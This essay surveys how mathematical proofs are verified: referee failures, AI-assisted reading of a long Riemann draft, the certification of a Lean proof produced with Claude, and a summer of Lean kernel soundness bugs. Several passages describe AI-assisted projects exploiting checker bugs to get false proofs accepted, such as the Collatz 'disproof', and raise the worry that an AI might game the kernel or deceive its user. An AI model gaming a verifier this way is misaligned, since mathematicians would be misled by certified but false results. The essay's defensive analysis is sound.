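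But even a failed attempt can narrow a disagreement. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist and not a mathematician, had submitted a long paper claiming that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. The journal's reviewer didn't look for an error, but said that claimed proofs of this problem almost always hide a subtle mistake, that few number theorists would agree to search for it, and that Fukui should use AI coding agents to help formalise the argument in Lean.

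Fukui did so over several months. Lean accepted the simpler cases, but the general case depended on a claim that the paper had skipped. The paper showed that certain polynomials were not squares of other polynomials, when it needed to show that they never took square values. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial, but at t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square. Lean confirmed that the missing claim would imply the theorem, and Fukui found no proof of it in the paper's sixty pages. Anyone who wants to repair the argument can now start from that claim. A partial formalisation of Mochizuki's papers might provide a similar starting point for Corollary 3.12.

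### How much ordinary referees catch

Most papers receive far less attention than these. The editors Greiffenhagen interviewed usually ask for quick opinions on a paper's importance before they turn to its correctness. The mathematician Melvyn Nathanson wrote that many papers in refereed journals, probably most, are not really refereed.

Granville describes spending weeks refereeing a 104-page paper in his own field, and still not feeling he had to check every detail. Selective reading is efficient because standard arguments usually work. But authors often go wrong by quoting a published theorem without noticing an assumption that its author made several pages earlier, and a referee who finds the quotation plausible may not look up the original.

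There is less evidence on how many errors get through. Fukui cites a study by Joseph Grcar, which found that published mathematics is not notably freer of error than other fields but has a very low rate of published corrections. If both findings are right, many errors probably stay in the literature, though the findings don't show how many of those errors matter. Philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, describe human proofs as often incomplete or "peppered with small mistakes", and an expert can repair most small mistakes in passing.

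Mathematicians can also disagree about a proof short enough to read in full. Inglis, Mejía-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians whether an argument from undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. They were substantially divided, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Most who accepted it still did after reading an objection that other mathematicians had raised, so overlooked flaws probably don't fully explain the disagreement. The mathematicians seem to have had different standards for what an author may leave out, whereas a kernel applies the same standard to every proof.

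Agreement among the judges would not have shown that they were right either. Benedikt Löwe has pointed out that, in general, the rate of agreement between referees does not show whether they judge correctness reliably, because two referees may miss the same mistake.

### Trusted authors

Refereeing can find a very subtle gap when it works well. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, at the end of three lectures. Granville recalls that experts believed it before they had a manuscript, because Wiles had an excellent record and the plan sounded feasible. During refereeing, questions from Nick Katz exposed a gap. Wiles and his former student Richard Taylor repaired it about a year later, and the *Annals* published the two resulting papers in May 1995. Fukui points out that the conditions were unusual, because the best possible experts were reading the most important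 result in decades.

The same journal's referees missed a serious mistake in a paper by Daniel Biss in the early 2000s. The error, in Proposition 4.5, invalidated the main result, which had seemed plausible to experts. Nikolai Mnev, a mathematician in St Petersburg, found the error and told Biss and some specialists privately. After four years without a correction or retraction, Mnev published his observations because he worried that others would build on the result. Biss's papers in other leading journals contained similar mistakes. In 2017 another journal retracted a 2002 paper of his on the grounds that its definitions were ambiguous and most of its results false.

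Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal, found errors of this kind in his own work. Years after publication he discovered that a key lemma in one of his important papers was wrong. The main claim of another paper, which he published with Mikhail Kapranov in 1991, was false. Carlos Simpson had pointed out the mistake, but according to Granville, Voevodsky took 15 years to acknowledge it because he first wanted to understand where his intuition had failed. Voevodsky said the errors survived because a technical argument from a trusted author, if it is hard to check and resembles arguments known to be correct, is "hardly ever checked in detail". He spent his last years on new foundations for machine-checked mathematics.

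An author's record is reasonable evidence that a proof is broadly right, and it served mathematicians fairly well with Wiles, whose plan for proving Fermat's Last Theorem worked despite a gap in his first version. But it is a poor guide to whether a particular lemma is right. A proof assistant's kernel checks every proof the same way, whoever wrote it, which removes this source of error, at least for work that someone formalises.

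### Whether later use finds the mistakes

Defenders of the existing system can reply that serious errors in important results come to light later, when other people use them. Granville agrees that mathematicians usually find such errors by applying the result, deducing something false or suspicious, and only then going back to the proof.

For example, in 2003 Dan Goldston and Cem Yıldırım announced a breakthrough on gaps between primes. Near a large number N, the average gap is about the natural logarithm of N, so it grows without limit. Goldston and Yıldırım claimed that for any fraction of the average, however small, infinitely many gaps are smaller than that fraction. They wrote out the new part of the proof in detail but only sketched some technical lemmas, which looked like known ones, and the work was widely believed. Andrew Granville and Kannan Soundararajan then extended the method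 and found, to their surprise, that it gave infinitely many gaps of at most 16. This was so close to the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many gaps equal 2, that they became suspicious. They traced the problem to one of the lemmas, which held in low dimensions but failed in high ones, and found a counterexample.

Goldston and Yıldırım later worked with János Pintz to find a correct version, which eventually led to a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 246. This example is the strongest support for the reply. Software engineers rely on something similar when they trust a program that has been in use for years, and the overflow in Java's binary search was discovered when it broke a user's program.

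However, using a theorem can reveal a mistake in its proof only if the theorem is false, because correct applications of a true theorem never lead to a contradiction. Four colours are enough for any map, so nobody could have discovered Kempe's error by applying his theorem. The classification of the finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, had a similar gap. Mathematicians announced the proof complete in 1983, but one case remained open until Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith settled it in 2004, in more than 1,200 pages. Until then, anyone who relied on the full list was relying on a statement that was true but unproved.

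Later use can expose an error only if people build on the result. The twin prime conjecture attracts people who will push a new method as far as it goes, but an error in a paper that nobody uses may stay there indefinitely. It may do little harm there, though an AI system searching the literature for a useful lemma could pick up a false one as readily as a well-tested one.

### A 940-page draft and its AI readers

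AI models can also look for mistakes in a proof written in ordinary prose, as a referee does, rather than checking a formal proof as a kernel does. A prominent example came on 20 November 2026, when Ravi Vakil, a Stanford mathematician and president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo. Masullo had worked for about 12 years, without AI, on a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns where certain functions connected with the prime numbers equal zero. Brian Conrad, his former adviser, had been reading the draft for months.

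Vakil had planned to wait about a year so that Masullo could revise the draft and enough experts could check it. He posted it early because a mathematician at Anthropic had released an AI-assisted proof in Lean that day. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* noted that mathematicians would probably accept the Lean proof before anybody fully understood it. About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had reported problems "identified with the assistance of different AI models" (quoted in Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

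Readers could find some of the problems without AI. APPSO's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, describes a heading on page 514 with nothing under it but a footnote reading "Include section." The chapter meant to deduce the Riemann hypothesis was two pages long, and a later chapter relied on a theorem from it that Masullo had never stated. The early chapters, however, had more than 300 pages that were largely complete, and one reader who went through the draft with AI tools thought those pages might contain a real contribution.

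Other problems were mathematical. Readers working with AI reported that a key calculation might be wrong and that another inference failed, according to *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026), by the Chinese news agency 财联社. Masullo said that he knew the draft contained many errors, that it was not ready to submit or circulate, and that he had meant to spend about a year improving it. Conrad said that it was undergoing major revision.

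The episode is therefore weak evidence that AI readers outperform experts. Masullo and Conrad already knew that the draft was unfinished, and nobody has published how many of the AI-assisted reports were right. The episode is better evidence about speed, since Granville needed weeks for 104 pages and these readers had specific objections to a 940-page draft within a working day.

A specific objection is useful even if the model that raised it is unreliable, because a mathematician can check the step in question. A model's failure to find an error is harder to interpret. Suppose that 30 of 100 long manuscripts contain a serious error, and that a model detects the error in 80% of those and never flags a sound manuscript. It will pass 76 manuscripts, of which 6, or about 8%, are wrong. A second, equally accurate model would reduce that share to below 2% if its misses were independent of the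 first model's. If both models miss the same errors, the share stays at 8%, just as a near-copy of a test that a program has already passed adds little evidence.

The rates in that example are invented, and measuring the real ones is difficult. Comparing a model's verdicts with human reviewers' is not enough, because the reviewers are inconsistent. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent about 10% of its submissions to two independent committees in 2014 and again in 2021. Both times, one committee rejected about half the papers that the other had accepted. Those committees judged importance as well as correctness, so their disagreements do not measure how often reviewers miss errors.

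A better test gives models papers with known faults. Zhang and Abernethy did this in 2025 with a collection of withdrawn papers, using another language model to mark the answers. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* reports that the leading reasoning models did best, but that Zhang and Abernethy still recommended human oversight. Models have improved a great deal since then, so those scores are probably out of date. Even with better models, the test includes only faults that somebody has already noticed, so it cannot measure how often a model finds the kind of error that expert readers overlook for years, as they did in Voevodsky's papers.

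## The Riemann hypothesis proof released as Lean code

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the AI model Claude, as 175,187 files of Lean code. This was the proof that prompted Vakil to post Masullo's draft early. The files contain about 17 million lines, likely more Lean than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. A four-page note describes how Alpöge and Claude arrived at the argument, but there was no prose version of the proof for a referee to read. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct.

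Alpöge is a number theorist at Anthropic, but Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that claimed proofs of this hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong. That makes the certification the best example of mathematics being a special case, because people who did not understand the proof, and did not need to trust whoever wrote it, established in about a day that it was right.

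They followed a procedure that Buzzard had set out eight days earlier in his Xena post on AI-generated Lean code. The procedure is to check that the formal statement is the right one, and that the code compiles, proves that statement, and does not exploit a bug in Lean's kernel.

### A statement older than the proof

For a complex number s with real part greater than 1, the zeta function ζ(s) is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + ⋯. The function has a standard extension to every other complex number except s = 1, where it becomes infinite. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. If true, this would give the best possible limit on how far the count of primes strays from its expected value.

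*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) gives Mathlib's one-line Lean statement of the hypothesis: for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then s has real part 1/2.

Checking the statement guards against a valid proof of the wrong theorem, such as Fermat's Last Theorem only for exponents that are multiples of 4. An author who writes both the statement and the proof can weaken the statement, by accident or on purpose, until the proof works. Alpöge could not do this, because experts in Lean and number theory had written and vetted Mathlib's statement before his proof existed.

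Fukui recounts why the condition s ≠ 1 was added. A function in Lean has to return a value for every input, so Mathlib's zeta function has a value at s = 1, where the real one is undefined. That value was a by-product of how Mathlib constructs the function. Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that an early wording of the hypothesis depended on it. If the value had been 0, s = 1 would have counted as a zero with real part 1, and the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unconnected with prime numbers. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll proved that the value is about −0.98, so the early wording was sound. The current wording excludes s = 1 explicitly, so readers no longer need to know the value.

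It would have been worse if `riemannZeta` had been subtly the wrong function, with zeros that happened to be easier to control. Expert reading is one safeguard. Fukui describes another, which Sutherland added. Sutherland used separately formalised theorems, based on work by Robin and Lagarias, to turn the result into inequalities about whole numbers, with no reference to zeros.

Lagarias's inequality is that the divisors of a whole number n add up to less than H + eᴴ ln H, where H is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. For n = 12, the divisors add up to 28, and the right-hand side is about 28.32. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when the inequality holds for every n greater than 1. This equivalence has been proved in Lean for Mathlib's zeta function, and it is hard to see how anyone could have done that if Mathlib had defined the wrong function.

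### Building 175,187 files

A Lean project that does not compile does not establish its final theorem. It may be missing a file, contain an unfinished proof, or work only with the author's altered copy of Lean. Sutherland, an MIT mathematician who edits a number theory journal, compiled every file without errors on the day of the release and confirmed that the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files he used matched the official ones byte for byte. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

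*Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (Schiller, 2026) describes a build that took 52 hours on a 20-core machine and produced 98 gigabytes of output. The build required no knowledge of number theory.

Since a Lean project can build with `sorry` or an invented axiom in it, Sutherland also listed the axioms behind the five headline theorems. These are the Riemann hypothesis and four results about its generalisation to Dirichlet L-functions, a family of relatives of the zeta function. All five depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland then ran every compiled file through the kernel again, in case any code had added a result during the build without a kernel check. Schiller checked for the same problem by searching the source text for words that could indicate a bypass of the kernel. Most did not occur. He read each of the few matches and found none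 that added a result without a kernel check.

### Matching the theorem to the statement

A seventeen-million-line proof could end with a theorem that looks exactly like Mathlib's Riemann hypothesis but uses a different zeta function, or a different meaning of "equals", defined far from the last line. A human reader could easily miss the change.

The Lean and Mathlib communities wrote a file that states the Riemann hypothesis without a proof and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools, comparator and con-leche, then checked that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. According to Sutherland, the exported file for the five statements and everything they depend on is 351 megabytes, and the one for the complete proof is 61.6 gigabytes. A reader can judge whether the theorem is the right one by reading one line and the Mathlib definitions behind it, without reading Alpöge's code.

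Schiller ran a simpler test of his own. He wrote the statement out in full, without using the name `RiemannHypothesis`, and Lean accepted Alpöge's theorem as a proof of it.

### Several independent checkers

The remaining danger was a soundness bug. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains that Lean's developers have long recommended running important proofs through several checkers, in the hope that a bug in one will not be in another. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding such bugs, and some people began to worry that an AI system might exploit one instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner, who wrote con-leche, has not yet seen an AI system try this without being asked.

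According to Sutherland's log, the checker nanoda, written in Rust, accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Con-leche accepted the proof's 1,468,418 declarations in just over three minutes. A third checker, lean4lean, accepted every file, though five needed a higher step limit. Older versions of con-leche and another checker, con-ron, returned no verdict because they could not handle one kind of definition in the proof. When Sutherland last updated the log that evening, Lean's own kernel was still checking the exported proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities reported the next day that both the kernel and con-ron had accepted it.

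Extra checkers protect only against bugs they do not share. A flaw in the rules of Lean's logic would affect every program that implements those rules faithfully. Con-leche and con-ron are more useful against such a flaw because each comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is consistent.

These checks also ran on an inert export, a data file that lists the steps of the proof. A checker only has to read this file, whereas compiling Lean code means running programs that its author wrote, and an AI-written archive could in principle contain malicious code.

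### A condition that is always true

A critic named Nielsen read down from the proof's final theorem and found that a condition meant to express a geometric fact was defined in the code as `True`, so everything satisfies it. Nielsen concluded that the archive proves only that the Riemann hypothesis equals itself.

Schiller traced all 1,478,219 definitions, theorems and other items that the proof depends on, directly or indirectly, and confirmed the observation that it uses the trivial condition and never the more demanding version elsewhere in the code. But Nielsen's conclusion doesn't follow, because a pointless step, such as establishing that 2 = 2, doesn't make a proof invalid. If a later step had needed real geometric information, the trivial condition could not have supplied it, and the kernel would have rejected that step. Schiller found places where the code creates the trivial fact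 and passes it along, but none where it extracts information from it.

The same definition would have ruined the theorem if it had been part of the statement. Someone who replaced "real part 1/2" with `True` would have a valid proof of a trivial statement. People must therefore read the statement carefully, but it is one line long and rests on a library that others had already examined. The rest, which nobody has read, can be strange without affecting whether the theorem is proved. Programs have to meet further requirements because people run and modify them. A program that always gives the right output may still be too slow, or impossible to repair.

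### Whom the checkers had to trust

Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered the mathematics around his argument, and he credited Claude with a decisive choice in the proof. Either admission would have worried a referee in an ordinary submission. Experts believed Wiles before they had a manuscript largely because of his record, and even his proof had a gap. The checks on this proof would have had the same result if the author had been careless or the model had been trying to deceive him.

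Alpöge was unreliable on one point, but it gave nobody reason to revise their opinion of the theorem. His note said that a written version of the proof would be more than 250,000 pages long. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that three days later he said this had been a joke and the real figure was about 60,000.

His reputation may still have affected how quickly people looked. Fukui points out that the kernel would have treated the same files identically if they had come from an unknown author, but dozens of people might not have run them on their computers overnight.

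Accepting the proof still requires trusting that Mathlib's definitions are right, that set theory is consistent, and that several programs, written by different people and run on different machines, did not all fail on the same proof. The last two assumptions are very safe by the standards of either field, and mathematicians already rely on the consistency of set theory. The first depends on human judgement, but thousands of other theorems use the same library, so an error in its basic definitions would probably cause problems elsewhere.

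### Five jobs of a referee

According to Fukui's history of refereeing, an editor who sends a paper to referees is asking five things at once: whether the argument is correct, whether it proves what the author claims, whether the result matters, whether others can understand it, and, indirectly, who should get the credit.

The kernels fully checked the proof's correctness. To establish faithfulness, people first decided what the formal statement should be, and years later the comparison tools confirmed that the proof proved that statement. Fukui concludes that the people who wrote and vetted Mathlib's statement were in effect the referees of Alpöge's theorem, though they could not have known it. This is true of the Riemann hypothesis but, as he accepts, not of most mathematics, where authors usually choose their own statements and no library has recorded them in advance.

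Nobody needed a referee to say that the Riemann hypothesis matters. For an ordinary theorem somebody would have had to make that judgement.

Credit for the proof is harder to assign. Alpöge guided the search and released the proof, but by his account, Claude found much of the argument and other people will do most of the explaining. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a two-year wait, and general acceptance before it awards its prize for the problem. Fukui thinks such rules belong to a time when nobody could check correctness directly. Fukui may be right about correctness, but the delay also gives a committee time to work out who contributed what, which the Lean files do not record.

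On 20 November, nobody understood the proof well enough to explain it completely. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) lists three results from that day in decreasing order of how "digested" they were. Alpöge was an author of all three, and all involved heavy use of AI.

Tao ranked highest a proof that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, allow a smooth flow to break down in finite time. It came with a readable paper. He placed a similar result for the Navier-Stokes equations, which include friction, second. Its strategy was broadly clear, but he thought the paper still needed work before it was a professionally written proof. The Riemann hypothesis came last because its proof existed only in Lean. All three results had formal proofs in Lean, so Tao's ranking reflects something that a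 machine check does not measure.

### From a certificate to an explanation

On 25 November, Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, released a shorter version of the proof that proves the same five theorems. Its compact edition has 112,827 lines, about 1/150 the length of the original, and independent checks under six kernels finished the next day. Fukui quotes the accompanying notice: "No mathematician has read it through". A shorter formal proof is easier to study, but Sernau's version, like Alpöge's, was certified but unread when it was released.

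People had begun writing guides before that. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo put out a 164-page draft the day after the release and a 265-page draft the next day. The longer draft reduces the proof's central inequality to 13 hypotheses, which it does not itself prove. Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into 14 components and links each step to the Lean source.

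According to the atlas, the proof has one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that turn it into the theorem. The estimate concerns a weighted sum over the prime numbers up to x, minus its expected size. If the zeta function had a zero with real part greater than 1/2, this difference would sometimes be large and positive. The estimate shows that it never gets large enough, which excludes such zeros. Apart from those at the negative even integers, the zeta function's zeros are symmetric about the line with real part 1/2, so none of these lie to the left of the line either.

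Liu (2026), in *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, explains where the estimate comes from. The argument constructs a very large determinant and bounds it from above and below. The remainder is subtracted in the upper bound, so if it were too large, the upper bound would fall below the lower bound, which is impossible. Proving the two bounds is nearly all of the work and draws on a great deal of modern number theory.

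Liu's paper runs to about 700 pages and appeared by the end of November. It gives the full prose proof that Alpöge's release lacked, and it generalises the result of an earlier paper by Liu on the Riemann hypothesis itself. It follows Sernau's shorter arrangement but cites only the existing mathematical literature and does not rely on the Lean code. Liu wrote it with help from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The certificate for the Lean code does not cover this text, so readers still have to check it. An error in it would not affect the theorem but would make the explanation wrong. Liu thanks one reader for pointing out an error.

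Other accounts are much shorter but leave out the difficult part. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, deduces the hypothesis from an average of a sum over primes, but states that the paper does not derive the arithmetic bound this requires. On 24 November Anurag Sahay, Will Sawin and Lior Silberman proposed a Polymath project, an open online collaboration whose goals include a human-readable proof of the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation.

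DeMillo and Lipton had challenged AI developers to send somebody to explain one of their proofs to an audience. The Riemann hypothesis proof was unreadable, but mathematicians still wanted an explanation. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about it.

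Their objection that such a proof conveys only one bit of information looks weak in this case too. On 29 November, nine days after the release, Liu and the company AxiomMath independently posted papers that use the same strategy with determinants to extend the result to zeta functions of certain larger number systems. Mathematicians took about as long to extend Viazovska's sphere-packing method from 8 dimensions to 24. The comparison is imperfect because people had understood Viazovska's proof and adapted it themselves. Fukui argues that methods spread only through human minds. If AI systems can apply a method to a new problem before any person has understood it, that is no longer true, and quick reuse is no longer a good sign that somebody understands the proof.

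## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The checkers that accepted the Riemann hypothesis proof in November 2026 are programs, and four months earlier two of them had accepted an invalid proof. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean project, produced with AI assistance, that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture. It contained no `sorry` but exploited a soundness bug, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, accepted it.

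Lothar Collatz conjectured that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 7, this gives 22, 11, 34, 17, 52, 26, 13, 40, 20, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Paulson (2026) points out in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that the problem is nearly a century old and that extensive testing has found no exception. A disproof would have to show that some number never reaches 1, either because it enters a different loop or because the values grow without limit.

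Kumar's project showed neither. The bug made it possible to prove `False`, a proposition that should have no proof, and anything follows from that. To see why, suppose that someone has proved both A and its negation. Since A is true, "A or B" is true for any B, and since A is also false, B must be true. The patch notes from Lean (2026) warn that the bug could yield a proof of any theorem. The same bug could have been used to prove the Collatz conjecture, so the disproof gave no information about whether the conjecture is true.

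### Two unrelated faults

In Lean, the definition of a type can refer to the type itself. A tree, for example, might consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles nested definitions like this by generating a simpler helper definition. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the helper definition could omit parts of the original, which the kernel then never checked. An expression in those parts that broke Lean's typing rules could go unnoticed and lead to a proof of `False`.

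Chris Bailey's nanoda did check that spot, but it failed to verify a name in one kind of expression. Jeremy Chen had reported this bug, and a fix was available a week before anyone reported the one in Lean's kernel. The expression that the kernel failed to check in Kumar's project happened to be one that the unfixed nanoda accepted.

It is suspicious that two such bugs fitted together so neatly. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but, according to de Moura, can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner suggested that both bugs surfaced at once because models strong enough to find them had just become available. If Breitner is right, bugs in different checkers will tend to surface together, and anyone who relies on several checkers needs to keep them all up to date.

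On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the project to a short proof of `False` and reported it. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later and released a patched version the same day. The response was quick partly because people can see that a proof of `False` means something is broken without knowing any number theory. The conjecture's fame also helped, because it made people look. A false proof of an obscure and plausible lemma might have gone unnoticed for longer.

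De Moura calls the fault an implementation bug, not a flaw in Lean's theory. The rules of Lean's logic never allowed the offending expression, but the kernel omitted a check that the rules require. A flaw in the rules would have been much worse, because every correct checker would share it. Nanoda, which implements the same rules, did make the missing check, and this is good evidence for de Moura's view.

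However, nobody had yet finished a machine-checked proof that the rules were sound. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean project was working towards one, and towards a proof that its own checker follows the rules, but the consistency proof did not yet cover this kind of definition. The lean4lean checker had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for these definitions was ported from the kernel. De Moura says that completing the verification would have exposed the bug.

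As they would have done for any other program, the developers added the exploit to a set of regression tests, which check that old bugs have not come back, and made the kernel check more of its own assumptions. The bug was reachable only through metaprogramming, in which a user's code constructs definitions and hands them directly to the kernel, so some people wanted to restrict metaprogramming. The developers rejected this popular suggestion, and De Moura replied that an attacker could bypass Lean's front end in other ways and that the kernel has to reject bad definitions itself, whatever produced them.

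### More bugs in the same summer

Lean had already fixed another soundness bug on 22 July, three days before Kumar published. According to Lean's patch notes, Patrick Hulin discovered it with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped the Lean developers search for more soundness bugs, using an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. De Moura published a second postmortem on 24 August, about the whole bug hunt.

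The August release notes for Lean 4.33.0 list twelve changes to the kernel. Five fixed soundness bugs, one fixed a possible soundness bug, and the other six dealt with lesser problems or added precautions. Three of those five bugs did not affect people who used comparator, the tool that Lean's manual recommends for untrusted proofs. The other two, including Kumar's, did affect them unless they also ran an outside checker such as nanoda. The September notes for Lean 4.34.0 list three more bugs that made it possible to prove `False`. That makes eight soundness bugs in two months, and Selsam reported six of them.

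The three from September show how varied such faults can be. One involved the kernel's test of whether two expressions are equal by definition. The test never accepts unequal expressions, but it sometimes rejects equal ones. To save time, the kernel stored the positive results and chained them together. If it had found A equal to B and B equal to C, it treated A and C as equal even if a direct test would have rejected them. Each such result was reasonable, but the outcome of a comparison depended on which comparisons had come before. An OpenAI agent turned this inconsistency into two different exploits, both of which nanoda caught.

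In another case, the kernel skipped a safeguard when it could not classify an expression, although it should have rejected the expression. Nanoda accepted the resulting false proof.

The remaining fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that manages memory while a program runs. The runtime keeps a 32-bit count of the references to each object. This count could exceed its limit and wrap round, like the sum in Java's binary search. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could use the resulting corruption to prove `False`. Checkers that don't use Lean's runtime were not affected.

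Another runtime fault, outside the kernel's logic, made Lean accept an invalid proof. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows a nonsensical proof of the theorem with Lean's tick marks beside it. The cause was a function for extracting parts of a text, which malfunctioned when given extremely large positions. Ilunga's team found the fault while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. Lean also stopped accepting old versions of GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic with very large numbers, because bugs in them could make Lean's results unsound.

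These bugs probably did not affect accepted mathematics. According to the September notes, all three of that month's bugs require deliberately constructed input, so they matter to someone checking a stranger's proof but not to someone checking their own ordinary code. De Moura says much the same about the bugs Selsam found earlier, which could be triggered only through metaprogramming.

Rechecking everything gives stronger evidence. By October, a new checker with its own proof of correctness could check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. A journal that discovers a careless referee has no comparable way to repeat years of refereeing.

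### Paulson's case for smaller kernels

Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote about the Collatz episode within days. He said he was not gloating, since Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, but he thought Lean's design had made this one more likely.

One of Paulson's criticisms is about how much Lean's kernel has to do, since it contains special code for types defined in terms of themselves. Isabelle's developers instead construct such types outside the kernel, from a few basic principles. This is laborious, but a mistake in the construction can't produce a false theorem because the kernel still checks every step against those principles. Paulson borrows a comparison from Bertrand Russell, who likened postulating what one wants to theft and deriving it to honest toil.

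Lean's developers have since moved some way towards this position. Breitner wrote a tool called lean-inductive-models, which rebuilds these definitions from a few basic types and proves that the rebuilt versions behave correctly. It caught both exploits that the OpenAI agent had made from the chained comparisons. Arthur Adjedj is also working on a plan to simplify the kernel. Breitner considers the theory behind nested definitions plausible and the worries about it exaggerated, but agrees that the code needs intricate bookkeeping, which makes mistakes more likely.

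Paulson also objects to storing proofs. Isabelle follows a design by Robin Milner in which only the functions that carry out the rules of inference can create an object of type "theorem". Anything of that type must therefore have come from valid steps, so there is no need to keep a record of them. Lean keeps a complete proof, partly so that other programs can check it. Paulson compares this to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, when the first car breaks down, that the spare doesn't work either. He knew of no case where an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

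That was on 30 July, and it was out of date two days later, when de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the kernel mistakes in Selsam's first batch. This shows that the second check works more often than the Collatz case suggested, but because people had gone looking for these mistakes, it doesn't show that an independent checker has ever exposed a false proof that someone was relying on. Stored proofs also let several separate programs check the Riemann hypothesis proof in November.

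### Who checks the checker?

DeMillo and Lipton draw a broader conclusion from what they call, after Terence Tao, the "summer of Lean soundness bugs". They argue that anyone who accepts a Lean-checked proof has to trust the kernel, the compiler that turned the kernel's source code into a program, and the operating system it runs on. Checking those would require more software, which someone would also have to check. Formal proof was supposed to end doubt, but in their view it only hides it under layers of code.

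They cite a 1984 lecture by Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix. Thompson described a compiler with two hidden alterations. One added a secret way in to the login program whenever the compiler compiled it, and the other added both alterations to any new version of the compiler. Thompson could then delete them from the compiler's source code. Someone who read the source code of both programs would find nothing wrong, but the secret way in would still be there. Reading a program's source code is therefore not enough to establish what the program does when it runs.

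The regress argument is correct that no check can guarantee everything it depends on. But like Fetzer's objection, it gives no reason to prefer software tests, which run on the same compilers, or referees, who cannot prove that their own judgement is reliable.

DeMillo and Lipton also overstate it in two places. They include the AI model's reasoning among the things a mathematician must trust, although the kernel's check does not depend on where a proof came from. And they blame nanoda's failure on blind spots it shared with Lean's kernel, but de Moura says the two programs had unrelated bugs.

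DeMillo and Lipton have a better point about shared libraries. If one false lemma entered a library that everybody uses, anyone could derive any statement from it, which they call a "Single Point of Collapse". But people can easily recheck the whole library each time they fix a bug in a checker or write a new one, and this limits the danger. A false lemma could survive only if every checker still had a fault that let it through.

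This suggests a practical answer to the regress. Nobody needs a single foundation beyond all doubt if several checkers with as little in common as possible agree. A false theorem gets through only if they all fail on the same false proof. An altered compiler like Thompson's would have to sabotage checkers written in different languages without anyone noticing. According to Lean slides from June 2026, there are kernels in C++, Rust and Lean itself, and disagreements between them expose bugs that none would catch alone. By December, Breitner counted 36 checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site where anyone can submit one.

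### When checkers fail together

Suppose, for illustration, that each of three checkers accepts one in every hundred false proofs. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three accept the same false proof is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

Now suppose that one false proof in a thousand gets past all three checkers because of a weakness they share, and that their other failures are still independent. Each checker still accepts one false proof in a hundred, but all three now accept about one in a thousand, a thousand times as many as before. Adding seven more checkers with the same weakness would barely change that figure.

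Shared weaknesses of this kind turned up in 2026. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because it had inherited that part of the kernel's design. Nanoda's author had written it separately and in another language, but it still accepted one of the false proofs from September. All the checkers also implement essentially the same logic.

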